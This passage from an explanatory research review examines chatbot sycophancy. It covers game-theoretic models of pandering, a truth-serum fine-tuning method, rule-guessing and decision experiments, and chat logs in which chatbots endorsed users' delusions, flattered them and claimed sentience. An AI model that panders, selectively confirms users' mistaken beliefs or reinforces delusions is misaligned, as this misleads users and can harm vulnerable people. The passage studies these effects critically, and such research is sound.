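| 1 | 15% | 7.5% | 13.5% |

If the user breaks ties at random, the uninformed chatbot does best to give a moderate answer, which she is more likely to find plausible. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this pandering as a form of sycophancy. To prevent it, she has to make up for the lower chance that she will find an extreme answer plausible, where "extreme" means only that the answer seemed less plausible beforehand. When she finds both chatbots' answers plausible, she picks the uninformed chatbot's answer 45% of the time on average if it is moderate and 90% of the time if it is 1.

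The uninformed chatbot then gains nothing by pandering. The informed one does worse if it lies, because a false answer may fail a test that the true answer would pass. The judge picks the informed chatbot 86.5% of the time. As long as she has to pick one of the two, no other procedure, including a debate between them or a selection rule she commits to in advance, has an equilibrium in which she does better.

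The same pandering returns if a chatbot's reward depends directly on how likely the judge thinks it is to be informed. If two answers both pass, she finds them equally credible, so they would earn the same reward, just as when she breaks ties at random. A conscientious rater who gives equally credible answers equal scores can therefore encourage sycophancy. The judge does not care which way a tie goes, so she has no reason of her own to favour extreme answers by exactly the right amount. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which the chatbots' answers are meaningless and she picks at random.

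Sycophantic errors can also return under three changes to the model, although the informed chatbot still tells the truth in each:

- If true answers cluster strongly around the middle, the uninformed chatbot stops giving extreme ones.
- If the judge already favours one chatbot, that chatbot becomes more cautious when it is uninformed. If she thinks it 60% likely to be the informed one, it stays between −2/3 and 2/3. If she thinks it 80% likely, it stays between −0.4 and 0.4. The less trusted chatbot still uses the whole scale.
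- If the errors in her own estimate have no fixed limit, she can never rule an answer out completely. The uninformed chatbot then uses the whole scale but gives moderate answers more often than they are true.

Researchers could test the second change by showing people the same chatbot under a famous name and an unknown one, and checking whether, when people trust the name, its errors move towards what they expect. The system would have to learn or adapt to the change of name, since a model with fixed weights that never sees its own label would give the same answers under both.

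The informed chatbot reports what it knows honestly even if it does not know the exact truth, provided the other chatbot has only a noisier version of the same evidence. The proof does not cover chatbots with independent evidence, which may be more common when two companies train models on different data.

This kind of competition can also widen differences in knowledge without any tailoring. A judge whose estimate can be off by up to 0.3 becomes certain of the answer 73% of the time, compared with 37% for a judge whose estimate can be off by up to 0.9. By another measure the gap narrows, because the answers reduce the less informed judge's remaining uncertainty by more. The difference between the judges comes from what they know rather than which side they began on, so it is not polarisation in the sense used here.

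Hörner and Onuchic cite a survey by Angelucci and Prat (2024) that asked people to pick out true news stories from among false ones. People did somewhat better when the true story suited their politics, but the effect of partisanship was up to ten times smaller than that of socioeconomic background.

### What the judge is looking for

All this assumes that the judge wants to find the informed chatbot. Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, but the evidence on how much users seek out sycophantic systems is mixed. A simple extension, not in the paper, suggests how much a preference for agreement would matter.

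Suppose picking the informed chatbot is worth 1 to the judge, and picking an agreeable answer is worth an extra a. If the uninformed chatbot copied the distribution of true answers, she would pick the agreeable answer whenever one was agreeable and both passed. The uninformed chatbot would therefore give agreeable answers more often, which would make them more suspect. If the informed chatbot stays truthful, she becomes indifferent again when the uninformed one has raised the odds of an agreeable answer, compared with true answers, by a factor of

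(1 + a)/(1 − a)

The factor is about 1.2 when a is 0.1, and 3 when a is 0.5. A slight taste for agreement therefore brings back a little pandering. If a is above 1, she prefers an agreeable answer even when she knows it is false.

A judge who wants the better-informed chatbot may still mistake agreement for knowledge. Cheng and colleagues measured participants' trust in a system's capability and reliability separately from their trust in its integrity. Participants rated the sycophantic model higher on both, so many would presumably have chosen it if they had tried to pick the more competent system. Hörner and Onuchic cite experiments in which people thought news that suited their politics was more likely to come from a truthful source (Thaler, 2024), and in which many people failed to identify the expert when comparing expert and populist advice (Alysandratos and colleagues, 2023).

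The model rules out this mistake by assuming that the judge's own estimate is unbiased and that she knows how wrong it can be. If wishful thinking instead shifts her estimate by 0.2 towards the answer she hopes for, without her realising it, her test rejects the truth one time in three. The uninformed chatbot then gains by moving towards the hoped-for answer, wherever it lies.

### Providers with different aims

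In Hörner and Onuchic's model, a chatbot's payoff depends only on winning the comparison. Providers may also care about what the user does afterwards. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a user can get good advice from several such providers when none fully shares her interests.

In one example, a doctor consults AI models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose two companies have one drug each, and each model's payoff is the benefit to the patient plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug. The average of the two payoffs is the benefit to the patient plus 0.15, whichever drug she prescribes. The biases cancel out, so the drug with the higher average payoff is also the one she prefers.

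The general assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's payoff for every action and state. As in Bayesian persuasion, each provider commits to a rule for how its model converses, and the user knows all the rules. If one fully aligned model could teach her the best action, then in every equilibrium

her average payoff ≥ her average payoff with a fully aligned model − 2ε

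To prove this, suppose any one provider switched to telling the doctor everything useful. She would then make the best decisions. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each does at least as well as it would if she made the best decisions. The same holds for any weighted average of their payoffs, and one of those averages matches her own payoff to within ε.

Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who tries all the models and then uses only the one that helps her most. She no longer needs to be able to learn the best action, but she must judge correctly how much each model would help her. The providers in this version care about what she does, whether or not she picks their model, and are not competing for her subscription or approval.

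Sycophancy fits the assumption about the mix of providers poorly because competitors may share this bias. Suppose every provider gains 0.3 whenever the user keeps her current opinion. Averaging their payoffs leaves that 0.3 in place. The best choice of constant gives ε = 0.15, so the theorem guarantees only that she loses at most 0.3. Adding more providers with the same bias does not improve this guarantee. Companies that train on similar users' ratings could well share such a bias. Competition helps most with biases that differ between providers, such as each company's preference for its own products.

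The researchers tested whether suitable mixtures exist. In one experiment, a language model with a particular prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. Up to 100 rewordings of the prompt stood in for imperfectly aligned AI systems. The best weighted mixture of the systems matched the simulated human's judgments substantially better than the best single system did. The researchers found the same with average human ratings of films and with real people's answers to opinion polls.

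A mixture can put all its weight on the best single system, so it can never do worse than that system, and only the size of the improvement is informative. Rewording one prompt also probably produces errors that scatter around the original judgement, which is the easiest case for averaging. None of these tests gave the systems a common incentive to please the user.

Collina and colleagues also simulated a simplified version of the game in which the user picks one model. The providers adjusted their rules in response to one another until they reached an equilibrium. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and sometimes substantially better. The simulations support the result where its assumption roughly holds, but they do not show whether that assumption holds in the market for chatbots.

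### Answers that compete with each other

A developer can also set a model's own answers to compete and leave the user's approval out of the reward. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* does this with the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) devised for surveys where nobody can check the answers. The model answers the same true/false question 64 times, each time after reading the user's opinion. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". Its score is

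log(actual share giving its answer / predicted share) − KL(actual shares ‖ its own prediction)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all the responses' predictions. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second part penalises inaccurate predictions, using the same measure of divergence as in reward training. The calculation does not use the correct answer.

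Suppose the user says that a false claim is true. The table gives the first part of the score in three situations:

| Share answering "true" | Predicted shares of "true" and "false" | Score for "true" | Score for "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% and 70% | −0.41 | +0.13 |
| 60% | 30% and 70% | +0.69 | −0.56 |
| 60% | 69% and 29% | −0.14 | +0.31 |

In the first row, a few responses agree with the user, but fewer than the group predicted, so they lose. In the second row, far more agree with her than the group predicted, so the method rewards sycophancy. The penalty for bad predictions is meant to correct this by training the group to predict agreement.

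The third row shows the result when half the responses copy the user and the other half report their own conclusion, which is "false" four times out of five. Responses that privately concluded "false" predict that 66% will say "true", and those that privately concluded "true" predict 84%. These predictions follow from Bayes' rule if the model was equally likely to lean 80–20 either way. Because each prediction counts the response's own conclusion as only partial evidence about the rest, the group underestimates how many others privately concluded "false". "False" is therefore more common than predicted, even though most responses said "true". The two geometric means need not add up to 100%.

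The analysis assumes that each response acts like a Bayesian player with its own private conclusion, drawn independently from the model's overall belief, and that this conclusion is informative about what the others concluded. It also assumes that sycophancy changes a response's answer but not its private conclusion, and affects each response independently. Under these assumptions, honest answers score higher than sycophantic ones on average across questions if the group is large enough. The paper does not prove that training on the score makes the model less sycophantic. If every response agreed with the user and predicted with certainty that all would, they would all score zero and training would not correct them. If every response reported the opposite of its conclusion, the group would score as well as an honest one, so the method has to start with a mostly honest model.

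The main test used SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and 100 questions that it had not seen in training. Adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy when the opinion was included rose from 80% to 93%. Training had little effect on three of the four other small models on the same kind of question. In longer conversations, all five models held their position for more turns on average after training, and the improvement was statistically significant for three. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

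Training on synthetic examples with known correct answers did slightly better, reducing changed answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the compute. The truth serum is therefore most useful where developers lack correct answers to train on.

Some of the results do not fit the theory well. Rewarding accurate predictions alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full score, although that reward does not depend on the answer given. Robust BTS, a variant that makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups, did not significantly reduce sycophancy. A simpler method, the Peer Truth Serum, has weaker guarantees but worked about as well as the original. It rewards a response for matching another response, with a larger reward if the shared answer has been rare.

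The researchers conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers matters more than whether honesty is an equilibrium, but the scores in Robust BTS are also much noisier, which could explain its failure. Hörner and Onuchic's judge similarly favours answers that seemed less plausible beforehand, which keeps chatbots from pandering.

Whichever explanation is right, the method moves the model towards its own belief and away from the user's. If the user is right, this can preserve the model's mistake.

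## What experiments and chat logs show about beliefs and polarisation

Most of the results so far come from algebra or from simulated users who follow rules that researchers wrote for them. Experiments with people, and logs of their real conversations, can test whether beliefs change as the models predict. Four predictions matter most for sycophancy and polarisation:

| Prediction | Reason in the models | Evidence that would count against it |
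|---|---|---|
| Naive users polarise | They take messages tailored to their own side at face value | Camps that use a sycophantic system draw closer together |
| Informed users learn less than they would from an impartial system | They discount the system's agreement, which leaves them with less information | Users who know about the tilt learn as much as they would from an impartial system |
| Selected truths mislead | Users treat chosen facts as if they had come up by chance | Users who see chosen facts find the truth as often as users who see random ones |
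| Users demand agreement | Agreement wins approval | Users prefer a less agreeable system |

### True examples that fit the user's guess

The third prediction has the most direct test, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Batista and Griffiths model a user whose examples are drawn from her own guess at a rule instead of from the world.

If a user picks her guess at random in proportion to her beliefs, the sycophantic system's examples leave her beliefs unchanged on average, because they follow exactly the distribution she expected. Each user still becomes more confident as examples accumulate. In the long run she is certain of one rule, and the chance that it is the true one equals the probability she gave the true rule at the start.

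This kind of sycophancy therefore makes people certain without polarising them. If one camp starts out 60% sure that the vaccine is safe and the other 40% sure, then 60% of the first camp and 40% of the second end up certain that it is safe, so the gap is still 20 points. Whether the camps polarise also depends on how persuasive the system's messages are. In the spiral simulation, a system that was always sycophantic and could invent claims drove the same two camps 48 points apart, because it sent the most persuasive message every time instead of drawing one at random from the user's hypothesis.

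Batista and Griffiths then asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated the chance that they were right from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the second and third sequences, and its instructions differed between groups:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
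|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In the first three groups, every sequence had to fit the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people only through its choice of examples. That can be enough to mislead a participant who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and is then shown 8-10-12. With numbers up to 100, 48 sequences fit her guess and 125,000 fit the true rule, which is any three even numbers. If she thinks the sequence was drawn at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of her guess against the true rule by about 2,600. But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because of her guess, so the sequence should not have changed those odds. A random sequence that fit the true rule, such as 14-2-88, would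 have proved her guess wrong.

Participants who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot. This comparison was exploratory, but the difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance. In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. Even if none of the dropouts had changed their confidence, average confidence in the random group would still have fallen by about 48 points.

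The evidence is weaker on other points. People found the rule at different rates when shown sequences that fitted their guess than when shown sequences that contradicted it, but this difference could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths also report that the ordinary chatbot was statistically equivalent to one told to confirm guesses. But for rule discovery, they treated any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, so a group that found the rule three times as often as the ordinary chatbot's users could have counted as equivalent.

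A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to be enthusiastic and validating but was not told how to choose sequences. In this group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, so the extra praise did no visible harm beyond that already done by the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples. This fits the models' focus on the selection of examples rather than tone.

The task may exaggerate how misleading selected true examples usually are. Participants' guesses tended to be special cases of the true rule, so examples chosen to fit the guess could never expose the error. If a guess is broader than the true rule, examples chosen to fit it will sometimes break the rule. The chatbot was also the only source of evidence, and nobody had a stake in the answer. Batista and Griffiths point out that people hold political and social beliefs more firmly, which could make those beliefs harder to shift, but that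 chatbots may also be more reluctant to challenge them.

It is also unclear why the ordinary chatbot behaved as it did. Training on ratings may have taught it to agree, or it may have treated a participant's guess as a request for examples that fit it. The experiment had no comparison group working without a chatbot. People who choose their own test sequences in this task also tend to pick ones that fit their guess, so participants may have done no worse with the ordinary chatbot than they would have alone.

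### Choices that moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without a chatbot, and their results contradict the first prediction, at least for short conversations. Each of their roughly 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in a fund, or what a company would earn. Participants read about the decision, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. Both versions of the chatbot had a prompt meant to imitate ordinary consumer products, and one was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

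An AI grader checked which of 201 listed considerations the chatbot raised in each conversation. The ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the participant's leaning than when it opposed it. The table shows how one-sided each version was and how far apart the two camps' average choices ended up, in standard deviations:

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
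|---|---|---|---|
| Share of considerations that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the camps' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic one left it about where it would have been with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore works against convergence, as the models predict, but even the more sycophantic chatbot did not polarise choices.

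The pattern was similar for moral and non-moral decisions, for simple and complex ones, and for those with and without a correct answer. With the ordinary chatbot, the estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. In one task, which asked people what they would pay for coffee, it grew by a marginally significant amount. Chance would produce one or two such increases among 30 tasks.

Few experts expected this result. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would polarise choices in these tasks. Only 2.4% predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy itself would push them apart.

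That mistaken prediction would have come true if participants had reasoned like the naive user in the flu example. In that example, three in five news items point towards the truth, so even a user who is certain of her view expects only 60% of items to support it, and a less certain user expects fewer. The ordinary chatbot's considerations were 62% supportive. If participants had treated each one as such a news item, they would on average have become more confident in their leanings, and the camps would have moved apart.

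Some arguments may have affected participants more than others. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people are more likely to have overlooked the arguments against their leaning, so those arguments affect them more. A rough calculation, not in their paper, illustrates the possible effect. Suppose participants had already thought of 70% of the supporting arguments and none of the opposing ones, and that only new arguments count. Of every 100 arguments from the ordinary chatbot, about 19 would be new and supportive and 38 new and opposed. From the more sycophantic chatbot, there would be about 23 of each. The first chatbot would then weaken people's leanings, and the second would leave them unchanged, as happened in the experiment. The 70% is a guess chosen to fit the results, but researchers could measure the actual share by asking people to list their reasons before the conversation.

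Errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, and certainty rose by a similar amount both on those tasks and on tasks without a correct answer. These gains suggest that the ordinary chatbot also gave people useful information.

### Whether people allow for the tilt

The results for certainty suggest that participants discounted the chatbot's support less than informed users would. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by more than the ordinary one, even though it reduced errors by less. The difference in errors was not always statistically significant. Someone who understood that the sycophantic chatbot was simply backing her up should have been less certain after talking to it than after talking to the ordinary one.

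Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants what worried them about AI. Those who named sycophancy or flattery responded to the ordinary chatbot much as others did. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. They may have learned to discount the chatbot's agreement, or may have been better at getting useful answers.

Neither comparison properly tests the second prediction, because worried people and frequent users differ from others in many ways. In a proper test, researchers would tell a random half of participants how the chatbot selects its arguments, then compare what each half learned. Neither this experiment nor the rule-guessing one included such a test.

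### Beliefs that moved less than choices

Choices can converge while beliefs move apart, as they did for the naive users who each received a source tailored to their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann's data allow a partial check, because they asked participants after each decision how sure they were that the right answer lay above rather than below some threshold. The gap between the two camps' answers shrank by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could be chance. Beliefs about which side was right therefore did not polarise or clearly converge.

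Beliefs and choices also differed in the three tasks that offered only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with participants' certainty about which option was better, the estimated convergence across all 30 tasks fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. A small change of mind can flip a choice between two options, so such choices may exaggerate how far people's views moved.

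The experiment was also not designed to separate what people believed from what they wanted. Someone who leans towards keeping her money may think it is the right thing to do, or may just want the money. Egorov and Sonin's proposal to vary preferences and beliefs independently would help separate the two.

### Political attitudes

The decisions in that experiment were new to participants, whereas many people come to a political conversation with settled views. Rathje and colleagues studied attitudes on four highly polarised political issues. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the study found no effect of standard models, but models explicitly told to be sycophantic or to challenge the user sometimes shifted attitudes. Batista and Griffiths summarise the same research as showing that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants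 also came to rate themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and better than average. If people on both sides of an issue become more extreme, the gap between them grows, so this is evidence that strong sycophancy can polarise.

Both sets of experiments suggest that making a chatbot more sycophantic pushes people's beliefs further apart. An ordinary chatbot brought beliefs closer together in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, but left them where they were on political issues. This may be because people who follow politics have already heard the main arguments on both sides, so an ordinary chatbot can tell them little that would offset its sycophancy. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring which arguments are new to which people.

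Agreement can also increase people's trust in a chatbot without changing their views. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Sun and Wang (2026) of attitudes to self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI but attitudes stayed much the same. This trust could matter later, when the same user asks about a topic she is less decided about.

### How much agreement users want

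The evidence on whether people want sycophantic chatbots depends on which chatbots they compare. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred a chatbot that endorsed their conduct to one that criticised it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, already sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one, without telling participants how the two differed. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again for a later task, though this last difference was not statistically significant at the usual level.

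These findings are compatible if users' approval rises with agreement up to a point and then levels off or falls. Training on approval would then push a system to agree up to that point but no more. The cheap-talk models in which approval always rises with the user's opinion of her plan would overstate the incentive to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of agreement that users like best.

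They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 raised more supporting than opposing considerations on average. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the stronger version. Sycophancy showed no clear upward trend among models released since 2024. The comparison covers only the first reply to each message, so it can't show which models yield to the user later in a conversation.

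Participants wanted the chatbot for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, not for the decisions where it was most polarising. They tended to ask for it where they later found it useful. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points, nearly four times their preference for less sycophancy. In this setting, a provider would have gained more approval by improving its model than by adjusting how agreeable it was.

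An average preference can hide a minority who want much more agreement, and a system that can tell users apart could give it to them. Besides rating a system after a four-minute chat, users can show approval by continuing to use it, and the evidence on continued use comes from heavy users. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send or receive them.

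### Conversations that last for months

The logs come from 19 people whose conversations showed signs of delusional thinking. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues developed 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviour and had an AI model apply them to every message. Chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of chatbot messages, for example by telling a user that an idea could be worth billions.

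Moore and colleagues also report that most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, giving the share as above 80% in their introduction and above 70% in their results. Neither figure estimates π, the rate of sycophancy in the spiral simulation, because the paper's category of sycophancy includes messages that merely summarise what the user has said, which made up 36.3% of the total. A summary can show understanding without adding support for the user's claim.

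In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta and colleagues used essentially the same logs to ask who influences whom. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier endorsement raises the log-odds of another, and the effect then fades. They estimated its strength and its half-life, counted in turns by the speaker being influenced, for four routes. The last column shows how much each route contributed on average, once the effects of successive messages had built up:

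| Route of influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to her own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but less than a thousandth of that effect remained after five turns, compared with about a quarter of the chatbot's effect on its own later replies. On average, the chatbot's earlier endorsements of a delusion roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse one again and multiplied the user's odds of doing so by about 1.5.

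The spiral simulation leaves out this largest effect. Its system responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced, so a user who expresses doubt gets support for her doubt. The chatbots in the logs tended to keep responding as they had earlier in the conversation, so the simulation may overstate how easily a user can talk herself out of a false belief within one conversation. Starting a new conversation might help more than the simulation implies, provided the system keeps no memory of the old one.

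Mehta and colleagues' model fit better when it included the route from chatbot to user. This shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but something else could be causing both. For example, a sleepless night might lead a user to steer the conversation towards her delusion, and the chatbot might endorse it outright before she does.

The labelling could also create some of the apparent influence. The AI model that labelled each message saw the three messages before it. If a delusional reply from the chatbot made the model more likely to label the user's next message as delusional, influence would appear in the statistics even where there was none. This is a particular concern for the two routes between user and chatbot, whose effects fade within a turn or so. The labels describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

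### What selected cases can show

All 19 people came to Moore and colleagues because something had gone wrong. They had reported psychological harm, belonged to a support group, or had spoken to journalists, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Researchers can use such cases to show that a pattern occurs and to describe it in detail. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, and an average over ordinary conversations would not reveal a case like that.

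The studies include no comparison logs from people who talked to the same systems for as long without harm, so they can't show how often such patterns occur or whether the patterns cause the harm. If chatbots attributed grand significance to ordinary users just as often, the 37.5% figure would not help explain why the users in these studies became deluded.

Selection can even make an impartial system look sycophantic. In the spiral simulation, an impartial system sends alarming messages 40% of the time when the vaccine is safe, and about 0.8% of naive users still become falsely certain that it is dangerous. If a researcher collected only those users' logs, 60% of the messages sent before they became certain would be alarming, with about 36 alarming messages and 24 reassuring ones in a typical log. The system would seem to mostly reinforce users' fears, because only users with an unlucky run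 of messages entered the sample.

Simulated conversations avoid this problem because researchers can choose who takes part. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, built simulated users from the posting histories of people on Reddit. One group had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. The other had posted on subjects such as cooking and engineering. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, imitated each person using five of their posts and talked to one of three AI systems for 34 turns. A classifier then scored each message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled posts in the first kind of forum.

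With all three systems, scores rose over the conversation for the first group and fell slightly for the second. But the reported slopes can't hold for whole conversations. For GPT-5, a straight line with the reported average of 0.75 and rise of 0.021 per turn would end at about 1.1, above the maximum score.

Both groups talked to an AI, so the contrast between them reflects differences between the simulated users, not the AI's effect on them. A second comparison is more informative, because scores in the first group fell instead of rising when the researchers gave the AI system the score of the user's latest message at each turn. The system's replies therefore affected what the simulated user wrote next. But that user was a language model, which may follow a conversational partner more readily than a person would. The classifier also measures how closely messages resemble posts on certain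 forums, and someone who writes that the world feels unreal may still know that it is real.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison group. Suppose people answer a question correctly 50% of the time on their own, 60% after consulting a sycophantic chatbot, and 70% after consulting an impartial one. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot shows a gain of 10 percentage points, while comparing it with the impartial chatbot shows a loss of 10. Conlon and Schwardmann made the first comparison and Batista and Griffiths made the second, so their findings could both hold for the same chatbot and question.

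Rare harms are also hard to detect from averages. If none of Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,510 participants had suffered a serious delusion, that would rule out only a risk above about 0.2%. They cite 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026, and 0.2% of that is 1.8 million people. Even that limit would apply only to short conversations about assigned tasks. A chatbot could bring most people's decisions closer together and still draw a small number into delusional spirals over several months.

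The gap between camps is also a poor measure of spirals, because in Batista and Griffiths' model everyone becomes certain while the average gap stays the same. To detect a spiral, researchers need to track each person's confidence and compare it with how often that person is right.

The studies measure different parts of the models:

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
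| Rule-guessing experiment | How the choice of examples affects discovery and confidence | How participants thought the chatbot chose its examples |
| Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot | The tilt in the chatbot's arguments and its effect on choices | Hopes as distinct from beliefs, and the effect of repeated use |
| Logs from 19 users | How often certain messages occur and which messages tend to follow them | Beliefs, causes, and the risk to users in general |
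| Simulated Reddit users | How a system's replies change an imitated user's language | Any real person's response |

The tilt is the easiest of these quantities to connect with the spiral simulation. Suppose each consideration in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment counts as one message, and people's leanings are right half the time. A supportive share of 62% then corresponds to a π of 0.24 if the system can invent claims, or 0.5 if it only selects true ones. Both are above the levels, about 0.17 and 0.42 respectively, at which a naive user's false belief sustains itself. If she also sees one outside news item for every message, those levels double, and the measured tilt is too small to sustain the belief. This rough conversion suggests that how much people learn elsewhere, which none of these studies measured, could decide whether an ordinary degree of sycophancy is dangerous.

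They also did not measure the likelihood ratio that a user applies to a message, which distinguishes naive users from informed ones. Researchers could measure it by recording people's beliefs before and after a single message and varying only what they are told about its source. One group would be told that the system picked the fact at random, another that it picked the fact to suit their opinion, and a third would be told nothing. If the third group responded like the first, its members would be naive in the models' sense. If it responded like the second, they would already be allowing for the system's selection of facts.
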